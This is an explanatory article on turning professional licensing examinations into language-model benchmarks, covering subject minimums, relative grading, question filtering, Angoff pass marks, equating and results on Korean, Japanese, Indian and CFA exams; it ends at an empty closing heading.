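# Professional licensing examinations as benchmarks for language models: pass marks, relative grading and the filtering of questions

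## What is a licensing examination, and how does it become a benchmark?

A licensing examination is one that a person must pass, by law or regulation, before practising a profession. Lawyers, physicians, pharmacists and accountants commonly face one, as do customs brokers in South Korea and reactor operators in the United States. Since late 2022 researchers have regularly given these examinations to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether a model passes depends on rules that examining bodies wrote for people, and on choices that researchers made when turning the examination into a test for software.

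### A minimum for people, a ranking for models

Licensing examinations exist to protect the public from unqualified practitioners, according to *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025). A licence shows patients or clients that the holder has met the minimum standard for entering the profession. Margolis and colleagues cite estimates from 2015 that more than 1,100 professions in the United States require a licence and about 30% of workers need one. Licensing bodies usually also require a course of education and a period of supervised work. A high score has little official meaning. If the pass mark is 60%, a physician who scored 61% holds the same licence as one who scored 95%. According to Margolis and colleagues, the scores are not designed to predict success on the job or to separate applicants who have all cleared the minimum.

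A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed method of scoring, that researchers use to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its four components: a problem, a dataset with one part for training and another for evaluation, a measure of performance, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls model rankings the main scientific product of benchmarking. When researchers move from one dataset to a similar one, the order of the models tends to stay the same, but their absolute scores often change. Hardt adds that the order is less stable on the multi-task benchmarks now common for language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones.

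This makes a licensing examination an odd choice of benchmark. A pass usually depends on an absolute score, which is the part of a benchmark result that generalizes worst. *Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI with tests made for humans, accepts that benchmarks rank models reliably but denies that they support broad comparisons between models and people. Pass marks also rank models poorly, because every model above the mark gets the same result. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), a benchmark drawn from the Korean physician examination, was tested on five proprietary models, and all five passed both of the yearly exam papers that its builders marked under the official rule. To rank those five, a researcher must compare their scores in a range where the examination was not designed to distinguish between candidates.

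### One candidate under several rules

An item is one examination question together with its answer options and official answer. The answer key is the official list of correct answers published by the examining body. Accuracy is the share of items answered correctly, each item normally counting the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka write a benchmark score as an average error over the evaluation data, which for an examination of n items comes to:

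error = (1/n) × (sum of the penalties on all n items)

If the penalty is 0 for an answer that matches the key and 1 for any other, accuracy is 1 minus the error. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25% on items with four options and 20% on items with five.

The pass mark is the lowest score that passes. Testing specialists often call it a cut score, as in *Standard Setting for High Stakes Exams*, a guide from the American testing organisation HumRRO. Margolis and colleagues distinguish it from the performance standard, which is the level of competence that is just good enough. The pass mark expresses this level as a number on the examination's score scale.

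Take an invented candidate who sits a paper of 100 items in three subjects.

| Subject | Items | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil law | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Tax law | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Accounting | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Whole paper | 100 | 68 | 68% |

With a single pass mark of 60% on the whole paper, the candidate passes with eight items to spare. A subject minimum is a score that a candidate must reach in each subject, whatever the total. If it is set at 40%, the candidate fails, because accounting then requires eight correct answers and the candidate has only seven.

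An average-score rule is more lenient because it sets a minimum for the average across subjects, so strength in one subject can offset weakness in another. The candidate's average is (80 + 70 + 35) / 3, or 61.7%, which clears a requirement of 60%. This is lower than the candidate's overall accuracy of 68% because the 20 accounting items count as much as the 50 civil law items. Most Korean professional licences require both a minimum of 40% in each subject and an average of 60%. The candidate would fail under that combination, because the accounting score is one correct answer short of 40%.

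All of these rules are forms of absolute grading, in which passing depends on reaching a fixed standard, however many others reach it. Margolis and colleagues, who call this approach "criterion-referenced", consider it the most suitable for licensing. Under relative grading, passing depends on how a candidate ranks against the others. If 1,000 people sit the paper and the top 400 pass, a candidate who scores 68 passes when 350 people score higher but fails when 450 do. A language model is not ranked among the candidates, so researchers have to find a substitute for its rank, as they did for the Korean bar examination.

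### Why benchmark builders like these examinations

The appeal of licensing examinations is clearest in comparison with other sources of questions. KMMLU, a widely used Korean benchmark of about 35,000 questions, came from websites where people upload old examination papers. *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in 7.66% of the test questions, including 42 that revealed their own answers, and a 5.46% overlap between the training and test portions. Builders can avoid such faults by paying experts to write new questions, but the expense discourages them from replacing the questions later.

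For a licensing examination, an examining body has already done most of that work. Specialists write the questions, and the official key determines which answers are correct. Developers train models on enormous quantities of web text, so a model may have seen an old paper and its answers. A high score on that paper may then reflect little more than memory, a problem researchers call contamination. A new paper appears every year, but it too ends up online, so it helps only if the benchmark's builders keep replacing it.

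The examination also comes with a human standard. Few readers know what 60% on an academic benchmark means, but they understand what it means to pass the pharmacist examination. Hong and colleagues argue that a model should be checked against the standards of professional certification before anyone deploys it as a legal assistant. They also give a reason to use Korean examinations rather than translated questions. When they compared Korean licensing items with questions translated from an American benchmark, the models' scores on the two sets were fairly close in medicine but far apart in law, since commercial law differs more between the two countries than anatomy does.

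Researchers began testing language models on licensing examinations soon after the release of ChatGPT. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz bought an official practice paper for the multiple-choice section of the US bar examination and tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on it 107 times with different instructions and settings (*GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, 2022). The best combination scored 50.3%, compared with 25% for guessing and an average of 68% for human candidates, and they predicted that a model would soon pass the section. Jang, Yun and colleagues then got GPT-4 to score 66.18% on an examination in traditional medicine with a pass mark of 60%, where human candidates averaged 76.7% (*GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, 2023). By then GPT models had also scored above the pass mark on the US medical licensing examination. Benchmark builders have since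 turned to professions with less public text on the web. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) reports a baseline accuracy of 51.94% for a mid-sized open model on the American reactor operators' examination, and attributes the low score partly to the scarcity of public text on running reactors.

### How KMMLU-Pro came together

Hong and colleagues, from LG AI Research and the company OneLineAI, released their replacement, KMMLU-Pro, in July 2025. It has 2,822 questions from the examinations for 14 Korean licences, each legally required to practise the profession. Four of the licences are in law, three in tax and accounting, two in valuation and five in medicine.

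For ten of the licences, the team downloaded the official papers as PDF files from government websites. It took the rest from earlier benchmarks: the physician, dentist and pharmacist questions from KorMedMCQA, which covers Korean medical licensing exams, and the lawyer questions from KBL, which covers Korean law. OpenAI's GPT-4o converted the PDFs to text. Because it had trouble with tables and low-resolution pages, 23 human annotators reviewed the output, corrected errors and re-entered the tables. They also replaced images with written descriptions if these could convey the same meaning, and otherwise deleted the question. Finally, they discarded questions with more than one accepted answer.

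The annotation took eight working days, including set-up, and cost about $14,000, or roughly five dollars for each item in the finished benchmark. It was cheap because the annotators only compared text with a page and the official key supplied the answers, so they did not need to know any law or medicine. The team then searched FineWeb2, a large collection of web text, and the older KMMLU for word sequences that also appeared in the items. It found none, which suggests that neither contains verbatim copies, but such a search cannot detect paraphrases or copies in a company's private training data. The team has promised a new edition from each year's exam papers.

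Medicine supplies 1,205 of the items, or 43%, and law 696, so accuracy over the whole benchmark depends more on medical knowledge than on anything else. This is a good reason to count passes licence by licence, as Hong and colleagues also do.

### Choices that can change the verdict

Making a benchmark from a licensing examination requires choosing the year, the stage of the examination, the questions, the rule for passing and the prompt, and each choice can change whether a model passes.

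Whether a model passes can depend on the exam year, even under the same pass rule. *KorMedMCQA-V* applies one official rule to the physician licensing exams of 2022 and 2023. Of 32 general-purpose open models, nine passed the 2022 exam and twelve passed the 2023 exam, so at least three passed in 2023 but failed in 2022.

Many Korean licensing examinations have two or three stages, and the later ones require written answers. KMMLU-Pro contains only multiple-choice questions, so a model that passes it may have passed only the first stage of what a human candidate faces.

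Removing questions from an exam can unintentionally help a model pass. Suppose the invented candidate's accounting paper had three questions with diagrams, the candidate got all three wrong, and a benchmark builder removes them. The accounting score rises from 7 out of 20 (35%) to 7 out of 17 (41%), so the candidate now meets the subject minimum and passes.

Benchmark builders can also change the format of a question. Questions on the Japanese bar examination often require a joint judgement on several legal propositions, and some researchers have split them into separate true-or-false questions. Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, says that nobody had systematically checked such methods under the original format and scoring, and reports a pass without changing either. The format can make a large difference to scores. A model that judges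 single propositions correctly 90% of the time would get a three-proposition question entirely right only about 73% of the time, if its errors were independent.

Hong and colleagues followed the official passing criteria as far as they could with text-only questions, and the most accurate model did not pass the most licences.

The prompt, meaning the instructions that accompany each question, has no real counterpart for human candidates, who all read the same paper. Some models did worse on KMMLU-Pro with Korean instructions than with English ones, although the questions were always in Korean. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, scored 58.14% with English instructions and 28.74% with Korean. Much of that gap may be unrelated to professional knowledge, since the Llama 4 models tended not to follow the answer format that the scoring program required. For models tested with both sets of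 instructions, Hong and colleagues reported the results from the language with the better average.

Jang and colleagues found that changing the prompt raised GPT-4's score from a fail to a pass. With plain instructions it scored 51.82%, well below the pass mark. Adding Chinese characters to explain the traditional medical terms raised the score to 57.59%, and translation into English raised it to 60.47%, just above the pass mark. Instructions tailored to the examination raised it to 63.65%, and taking the most common answer from seven attempts produced the final score of 66.18%. The pass was still narrow, because the examination also requires at least 40% in each subject, and GPT-4 scored exactly 40% in public health and medical law, or eight items out of 20.

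## How do subject minimums and average-score rules decide whether a model passes?

GPT-4 would have failed the traditional Korean medicine licensing exam if it had given one more wrong answer in public health and medical law, even though its overall score was above 66%.

### The 40/60 rule as a formula

If an examination has k subjects and the candidate's percentage scores are s₁ to sₖ, the usual Korean rule is:

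pass if min(s₁, …, sₖ) ≥ 40 and (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k ≥ 60

Testing specialists call a set of subject minimums a conjunctive rule and an average-score rule a compensatory one. The Korean rule combines the two. With five subjects, a candidate who scores 40% in one still passes if the other four average 65%. A candidate who scores 39% in one fails even with full marks in the other four, for an overall average of almost 88%.

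Adding a subject minimum to an average-score rule can only turn passes into failures, mainly for candidates whose knowledge is uneven. Two models with the same average can therefore get different results.

Hong and colleagues applied the 40/60 rule to 12 of the 14 licences in KMMLU-Pro. Judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, need 40% in each subject but have no minimum average. The lawyers' examination passes only the top scorers, so the team used a fixed pass mark of 54.22% of the total instead.

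### Results by licence

The KMMLU-Pro results date from July 2025, and the models tested are now well behind the best. The results still show how the rule works, because many of the models scored low enough to fail. *KLEAR* (2026) uses the same questions to examine how much Korean benchmark questions require knowledge and how much they require applying it.

The table shows the percentage of items that four models answered correctly for each licence. The models are OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick, and EXAONE 4.0 32B from LG AI Research, which co-developed the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and EXAONE 4.0 32B ran with "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

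| Licence | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | Llama 4 Maverick | EXAONE 4.0 32B (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial scrivener | 54.55 | 50.00 | 38.38 | 41.92 |
| Lawyer | 49.33 | 56.00 | 41.33 | 39.33 |
| Public labour attorney | 71.55 | 77.41 | 62.34 | 60.25 |
| Patent attorney | 65.14 | 74.31 | 55.96 | 59.63 |
| Public accountant | 75.48 | 78.85 | 61.06 | 65.38 |
| Tax accountant | 67.23 | 70.17 | 56.72 | 57.56 |
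| Customs broker | 76.73 | 75.47 | 56.60 | 66.67 |
| Damage adjuster | 78.33 | 70.00 | 69.17 | 64.17 |
| Appraiser | 78.06 | 81.12 | 66.84 | 69.90 |
| Doctor of Korean medicine | 83.33 | 76.39 | 75.00 | 75.69 |
| Dentist | 88.39 | 84.09 | 76.34 | 68.60 |
| Pharmacist | 94.10 | 93.36 | 89.67 | 88.56 |
| Herb pharmacist | 95.49 | 93.03 | 90.98 | 83.61 |
| Physician | 96.67 | 92.67 | 90.67 | 87.33 |
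| All items | 78.09 | 77.70 | 68.10 | 67.67 |
| Licences passed | 10 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

o1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but Claude passed two more licences. Hong and colleagues see in this the importance of balanced competence across subjects. The scores by licence support only part of that explanation. o1 owes its lead to medicine, where it beat Claude on all five licences. Claude passed those five anyway, so o1's extra correct answers there earned it nothing. Outside medicine, Claude had the higher score on six of the nine licences.

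One of the two passes that separated o1 and Claude was the lawyers' examination, where o1 scored below the substitute mark of 54.22% and Claude scored just above it. That mark applies to the total, so balance between subjects played no part. Balance better explains the other pass. o1 failed the examinations for lawyers, scriveners and public accountants. It scored above 65% on every other licence but still failed one of them, almost certainly because it scored below 40% in a subject.

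Llama 4 Maverick and EXAONE 4.0 show the same reversal. Maverick answered slightly more items correctly but passed four licences, while EXAONE passed six. EXAONE passed the customs brokers' examination, where Maverick's total was too low. Maverick's bigger problem was uneven knowledge. It scored above 60% on nine licences but failed five of them, either because it missed a subject minimum or because its average across subjects was lower than its share of correct items. EXAONE scored above 60% on ten and failed four of them.

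A model can become more accurate and pass less often. When Alibaba's Qwen3-14B used thinking, its accuracy rose from 53.02% to 60.18%, but its passes fell from three to two. The loss of one pass may be due to chance. However, with thinking the model scored above 60% on all five medical licences, so its failures there came from low scores in particular subjects.

### Failing with 79% and with 89%

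No model passed the examination for public accountants or the one for judicial scriveners. The accountancy result is surprising because Claude with thinking answered 164 of the 208 items correctly (78.85%). With that total, its average across subjects could hardly have been below 60%, so it must have scored below 40% in at least one subject.

Hong and colleagues do not name the failed subject. If it had 40 items, Claude got at least 25 of them wrong, which is more than half of its 44 errors in the examination. The subject could be commercial law, which the examination covers, as the paper's sample accountancy item on share splits under Korea's Commercial Act shows. If filtering had removed many of the subject's items, far fewer errors would have caused the same failure. Without the subject scores, the accountancy result is weak evidence about models' accounting ability.

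The official rule for judicial scriveners is more lenient because it does not require a minimum average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking had the best score, 55.56%. This would have missed the usual 60% requirement, but under the scrivener rule the model failed only because it scored below 40% in at least one subject.

On the pharmacists' examination, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 88.93% of the items correctly but failed because it did not reach the minimum score in law. Llama 4 Maverick and the largest Qwen3 model also scored above 85% and failed for the same reason. o3-mini made only 30 errors in 271 items, but 13 errors are enough to fail a law subject of 20 items.

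Mistral Small 3.1, a much weaker open model with 24 billion parameters, seems to have passed the pharmacist examination under the official rule, which o3-mini failed, even though it scored 79.34% on the items, almost ten points less than o3-mini. It passed three licences in all, and the pharmacists' was one of only three on which it scored above 53%.

### Why law is the weak subject

Models often failed in law, which Hong and colleagues attribute to legal rules being local. They cite the wide gap between scores on Korean law questions and on translated American ones. But the translated questions cover professional law, jurisprudence and international law. The last two have little to do with American statutes, so the gap may partly reflect easier or more general questions. The small gap in medicine does suggest that the Korean questions are not much harder across the board.

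The pharmacist results are stronger evidence because all the questions were in one language and from one examination. The models scored above 85% overall but below 40% in law. A general weakness in Korean, or in taking examinations, would have lowered their scores in the other subjects too.

More reasoning helps less with law than with calculation. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, scored 66.83% on the accountancy items, compared with 50.00% for the company's earlier V3. The difference was smaller on the scrivener items, 45.45% against 38.89%. Thinking raised Claude's accountancy score by more than ten points but lowered its scrivener score by more than five. Hong and colleagues also varied how much text Claude and Qwen3-32B could produce while reasoning. Overall scores rose when the models could produce more, but the gains on the scrivener and herb pharmacist items were trivial. A model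 can work out a tax liability by taking more steps, but it cannot work out the contents of a Korean statutory provision it never learned.

### Japan's limit on dangerous answers

The Japanese physician examination adds a condition of a different kind. As Kasai, Kasai and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations*, describe the rule, a candidate must meet three requirements:

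- at least 80% of the points in the required section
- at least 70% of the points in the general section
- no more than three prohibited options

The actual pass mark for the general section varies somewhat from year to year.

A prohibited option is an answer so dangerous or unlawful that a doctor in Japan must never choose it. Each exam has 400 questions, and those from 2018 to 2022 had between 26 and 40 prohibited options. In one question, a bedridden man with terminal lung cancer begs his doctor to let him die that day. ChatGPT chose the option where the doctor offers to help him die peacefully at once. Euthanasia is illegal in Japan, and the correct response is to ask the man why he feels that way. In another question, ChatGPT chose to give oral diabetes drugs to a pregnant woman, which could harm the fetus. Removing the womb of a patient who wants children is also prohibited when there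 is a viable alternative.

The point score also differs from accuracy because some questions are worth more than others. The general section gives one point per question. In the required section, clinical questions are worth three points and the others one, so 100 questions carry about 200 points. Some questions ask for two or three options, and the candidate scores only by choosing all the correct ones.

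Kasai and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on six years of papers, a collection they call IgakuQA. "ChatGPT" here means GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Year | Required section: GPT-4 / ChatGPT / pass mark | General section: GPT-4 / ChatGPT / pass mark | Prohibited options: GPT-4 / ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 161 / 123 / 160 | 221 / 143 / 208 | 0 / 1 |
| 2019 | 170 / 100 / 160 | 215 / 150 / 209 | 1 / 5 |
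| 2020 | 168 / 118 / 158 | 219 / 148 / 217 | 0 / 2 |
| 2021 | 173 / 143 / 160 | 225 / 154 / 209 | 0 / 3 |
| 2022 | 164 / 124 / 157 | 228 / 163 / 214 | 1 / 2 |
| 2023 | 170 / 120 / 160 | 221 / 140 / 220 | no data |

GPT-4 passed in all six years, but it cleared the required section by only one point in 2018 and the general section by only one point in 2023. The 2023 pass covers only two of the three conditions because the team did not have that year's list of prohibited options. The answers that most students chose would have scored far higher than GPT-4, earning between 274 and 287 points in the general section from 2018 to 2022.

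ChatGPT fell short of the minimum mark in both sections every year. In 2019 it also chose five prohibited options, which alone would have failed it. In four of the five years with data, the older GPT-3 chose more than three. GPT-3 was hardly better than chance at avoiding these options, which are the most dangerous answers. It picked between three and six in the years with 26 prohibited options, and random guessing would pick about five if each belonged to a different five-option question.

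The limit on prohibited options never changed a verdict in these results, because every model that exceeded it had also missed both section marks. A separate count of prohibited options is still useful. Accuracy counts an offer of euthanasia and a clumsy word of encouragement as the same error, and an average can hide either one among hundreds of correct answers. A hospital would want to know if a model chooses prohibited options, even when its total is comfortably above the pass mark.

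### Fifty examinations under their own rules

*KokushiMD-10* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to ten Japanese health professions, including medicine, dentistry, midwifery and optometry. It covers each profession's examinations from 2020 to 2024, 50 in total. A model passed an examination if it met that examination's official threshold. The rules differ between professions; dentistry and midwifery, for example, combine scores from general and scenario-based sections.

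OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 70% of the examinations. Of the 33 models that worked from text alone, 12 passed at least one examination in 50 attempts. Six of the 11 models that also received the images passed at least one.

Some of those failures probably have little to do with medicine. Six models scored zero on every examination, which is far worse than guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged about 11 points in medicine, but Kasai and colleagues recorded totals between 260 and 297 for the same model family on the papers from 2020 to 2023. Kasai and colleagues showed the model three worked examples before each question, whereas Liu and colleagues described the required format in the instructions and told the model to return nothing else. Most likely, the weaker models gave answers the scoring program could not read. An official pass rule cannot correct for unreadable answers, and a table of passes and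 failures makes them hard to notice.

The two teams also disagree about prohibited options. Liu and colleagues write that selecting such an option results in automatic failure, which suggests that one is enough. Under that reading, GPT-4 would have failed in 2019 and 2022, when it chose one prohibited option each year. The limit of three given by Kasai and colleagues is more credible, because their team included a cardiologist practising in Japan and they list the limit beside the pass marks for each year from 2018 to 2022. Benchmark builders should still copy the limit from the health ministry's announcement for the year in question.

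### The same average, a different verdict

India's chartered accountancy examination has a rule much like Korea's but requires a lower average. Gupta, Singhania and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* that candidates need at least 40% in each paper and an average of 50% over a group of papers. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions from 14 papers at three levels.

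At the intermediate level, which has two groups of three papers, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the same average, 53.61%, but applying the rule to each group gives them different results. Both averaged above 60% in the second group, but GPT-4o fails it because it scored 20% in cost accounting, while Llama passes with exactly 40% in that paper. Both fail the first group, where neither averaged 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average at this level, 54.72%, but also fails the first group, with 20% in taxation and 33.33% in advanced accounting.

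These results fall well short of "acing" the examination. A single answer can also decide whether a model passes a group, because the scores imply that most papers have only about 15 questions. Law is not always the weak subject, since GPT-4o scored 73.33% in corporate law and 20% in taxation.

### Counting passes or reporting accuracy

Counting passes is better than reporting overall accuracy for finding gaps in a model's knowledge. A pharmacist who knows the drugs but not the law on dispensing them is not fit to practise, and an overall accuracy of 88.93% does not show whether a model has such a gap. Passes also make examinations of different lengths comparable. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged about 508 points in pharmacy and 115 in optometry, scores that are hard to interpret without the pass marks.

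Counting passes discards a great deal of information. Of the 32 larger models and settings that Hong and colleagues tested, ten passed exactly three licences, though their accuracy ranged from 49.49% to 62.05%. A developer could raise a model's accuracy from the bottom of that range to the top without changing the number of passes.

At other times a few more correct answers are enough for another pass. On the lawyers' examination, where the pass mark of 54.22% requires 82 correct answers out of 150, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80 without thinking and 84 with it. That four-item improvement, in a benchmark of 2,822 items, produced one of the two passes that Claude gained by thinking.

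Accuracy is therefore better for ranking models or tracking their progress, while the official rule is better for checking whether a good total hides a serious weakness. Researchers who apply the rule must calculate the subject scores anyway, so they lose nothing by publishing them. For example, the section scores in *KorMedMCQA-V* reveal differences between proprietary models that all passed. On the 2023 physician exam, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 95.2% in the largest section but only 70.0% in a section of 20 questions, where Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 95.0%.

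## Where does a pass mark come from, and what if none is published?

The Korean 40/60 rule requires the same percentages every year, however hard the questions are. Testing specialists are wary of round numbers like these. CLEAR's *Testing and Examinations*, an advice page from an association of licensing regulators, refers readers to guidance on the danger of arbitrary pass marks and the problem with 70%. Many examining bodies instead base the pass mark on the questions in each exam, and some keep it secret.

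### Adding up experts' estimates

The most common procedure is the Angoff method. It starts with an imagined borderline candidate, who in the words of Assessment Strategies Inc.'s *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014) has "the minimum level of knowledge and skills necessary" for a licence. Members of the profession read the paper item by item and estimate the probability that such a candidate would answer each one correctly. If p₁ to pₙ are the experts' average estimates for the n items, the recommended mark is:

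pass mark = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This is the score that a borderline candidate would get on average. Take an invented paper with five items and three experts.

| Item | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
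| Sum | 3.15 | 3.05 | 3.10 | 3.10 |

The averages add up to 3.10 correct answers out of five, or 62%. Nobody can score 3.1, so the examining body would have to require three or four correct answers. On a 100-item paper with the same mix of difficulty, the pass mark would be 62.

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) examinations, which investment professionals take, use a modified version in which the experts make their estimates three times. CFA Institute's *Where theory meets practice* describes the rounds. Each expert works alone in the first round. The group discusses its estimates and sees data on individual questions before the second, then learns how candidates did on the whole exam before the third. The experts then recommend a range of pass marks, and the institute's board votes on the final one.

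This is absolute grading, but the mark can still depend on the candidates, since experts who learn that most people found the paper hard may lower their estimates. Different methods can also produce different marks for the same paper, and ETS's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* covers seven besides Angoff's.

### Equating and scaled scores

Suppose the examiners replace item 5 in the example with an easier one that the borderline candidate has an 80% chance of getting right. The sum rises from 3.10 to 3.55, and the pass mark from 62% to 71%. A candidate who scores 65% would pass a long paper built like the first and fail one built like the second, although both pass marks represent the same competence. A raw percentage from one paper therefore cannot be used as the pass mark for another without adjustment.

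Examining bodies can avoid a new round of estimates by equating the exam papers, which means adjusting statistically for differences in difficulty. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) describes several ways to collect the data. In one, two groups of candidates take different papers that share some items. Suppose both groups average 75% on the shared items, which suggests that they are equally able. If the first group averages 70% on the old paper and the second 66% on the new one, the new paper is about four points harder. The simplest form of equating would then lower the pass mark from 62% to 58%. Without the shared items, the examiners could not tell whether the average fell because the paper was harder or because the group was weaker.

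Many bodies convert raw scores to a fixed scale so that the pass mark candidates see stays the same from year to year. In the example, 62% on the old paper and 58% on the new one would become the same scaled score. CFA Institute's *Understanding your exam results* compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, although each version of an examination needs its own formula. Level I of the CFA examinations has a scale from 1000 to 1900 with a pass mark of 1600. The institute does not publish the equivalent raw mark, which varies slightly between versions and is not necessarily 67%, even though 1600 is two-thirds of the way up the scale.

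Equating works only while the examination keeps roughly the same form, so CFA Institute set new pass marks in 2021, when it moved its examinations to computers and shortened them.

### Inferring the CFA pass marks

The CFA charter is a voluntary qualification, not a licence, but US states that require investment advisers to pass an examination exempt charterholders. Candidates must pass three levels. Level I has 180 separate multiple-choice questions, Level II has 88 questions grouped around case descriptions, and Level III has both questions of this kind and written-answer questions.

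The first researchers to test language models on these examinations had neither past papers nor a pass mark, because CFA Institute releases neither. Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, used five mock exams for Level I and two for Level II. For the marks they turned partly to candidates' estimates on Reddit. These put the average Level I mark at 65% in December 2019 and 71.1% in February 2021, and the Level II mark at 62.8% in June 2019. From this the team proposed two rules:

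- Level I: at least 70% overall and 60% in each topic
- Level II: at least 60% overall and 50% in each topic

The topic minimums have no basis in the official rules, since CFA Institute says no topic has its own pass mark. Callanan and colleagues themselves report a belief among candidates that they can pass Level I with scores below 50% in three or four topics.

They also applied their rules loosely. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 57.4% at Level II and fell below 50% in ethics, economics and portfolio management. This clearly fails the proposed rule, but they called the result "unclear". Their table also lists ChatGPT as passing Level I in two settings, with overall scores of 58.8% and 63.0%, although they conclude that it would probably fail.

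GPT-4's two Level II passes, with scores of 61.4% and 60.5%, were fragile for another reason. 300Hours' *CFA Passing Score*, a page on a site for candidates, estimates the pass marks from readers' results. It puts the Level II mark at 69% in August 2023 and never below 60% since 2012. GPT-4 would have passed only if the mark had been close to its lowest in more than a decade.

### The same rules for stronger models

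Patel, Chen and colleagues reused both rules in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (December 2025). They tested six recent models and three older ones on 980 questions. The Level I and Level II questions came from CFA Institute's own practice packs, and the Level III questions came from AnalystPrep, a commercial provider. To pass Level III, a model needed an average of 63% across the multiple-choice and written parts, a mark they took from 300Hours.

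The table shows the models' percentage scores when they were told to reason step by step. The last column is the average of the two Level III parts.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written | Level III average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0 | 92.0 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
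| Grok 4 | 95.9 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 | 62.0 |
| ChatGPT | 64.4 | 48.3 | 52.3 | 44.4 | 48.4 |

The first six models passed all three levels, as did GPT-4o. The highest score at any level was 97.6%, which Gemini 3.0 Pro reached at Level I when it answered directly. (The paper's abstract assigns this score to Level II by mistake.)

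How much these passes mean depends on how far the borrowed marks could be from the real ones. Estimates from 300Hours give a rough idea of the possible gap.

| Level | Overall mark in the study | 300Hours, range for 2012–2024 | 300Hours, latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 70% | 56–74% | 69% |
| II | 60% | 60–71% | 69% |
| III | 63% | 55–65% | about 60% |

The Level II mark looks about nine points too lenient, but the six recent models all scored well above the highest estimates, with lows of 91.3% at Level I, 85.8% at Level II and 73.4% at Level III. GPT-4's result does depend on the mark. At Level II it passes at 60% and 69% but fails at 71%. At Level III it fails at 63% but would pass at 60%.

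More models would fail under stricter topic minimums. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 each answered only 13 of the 24 Level II ethics questions correctly, or 54%. Both would fail if Level II had the 60% topic minimum that the study applied at Level I. The study set no topic minimum at Level III. If each topic in the multiple-choice part had a 50% minimum, four of the six models would fail. These include Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best model overall, which got 8 of the 12 performance measurement questions wrong, and GPT-5, which got 9 wrong.

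A candidate would not fail the real examination for this. CFA Institute adjusts for ethics only when a candidate is close to the pass mark, and none of the six was. The scores in single topics are better read as evidence of weak spots than as reasons to overturn a pass.

The pass marks are uncertain, and so is whether they apply to practice papers. 300Hours estimates them for live papers, so they carry over only if the practice papers are equally hard. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that AnalystPrep's cases may be simpler than the official ones and its wrong options less subtle. At Levels I and II, the practice papers would have to be far easier than the live ones to change the verdict for the six recent models. At Level III, a smaller difference in difficulty could change it.

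Level III results also depend on how written answers are graded. OpenAI's o4-mini marked them using the case, a reference answer and AnalystPrep's marking guide. No qualified person checked the marks, and Patel and colleagues warn that language models used as graders tend to favour long answers. Charterholders grade human candidates' answers, and a second grader re-marks those of roughly the middle 30% of candidates.

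GPT-5 would fail at a 63% pass mark only if o4-mini had overmarked its written answers by more than 20 points. The other five models have wider margins. An error that large is conceivable, because GPT-4o's written score differed by about as much between two studies. Mahfouz and colleagues reported 46.2% in 2024, while Patel and colleagues found 66.7% and attributed the difference to newer mock exams and a newer version of the model. The Level III passes are therefore likely but less secure than the passes at Levels I and II, for which Patel and colleagues' evidence is strong.

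### Privacy and construction certificates

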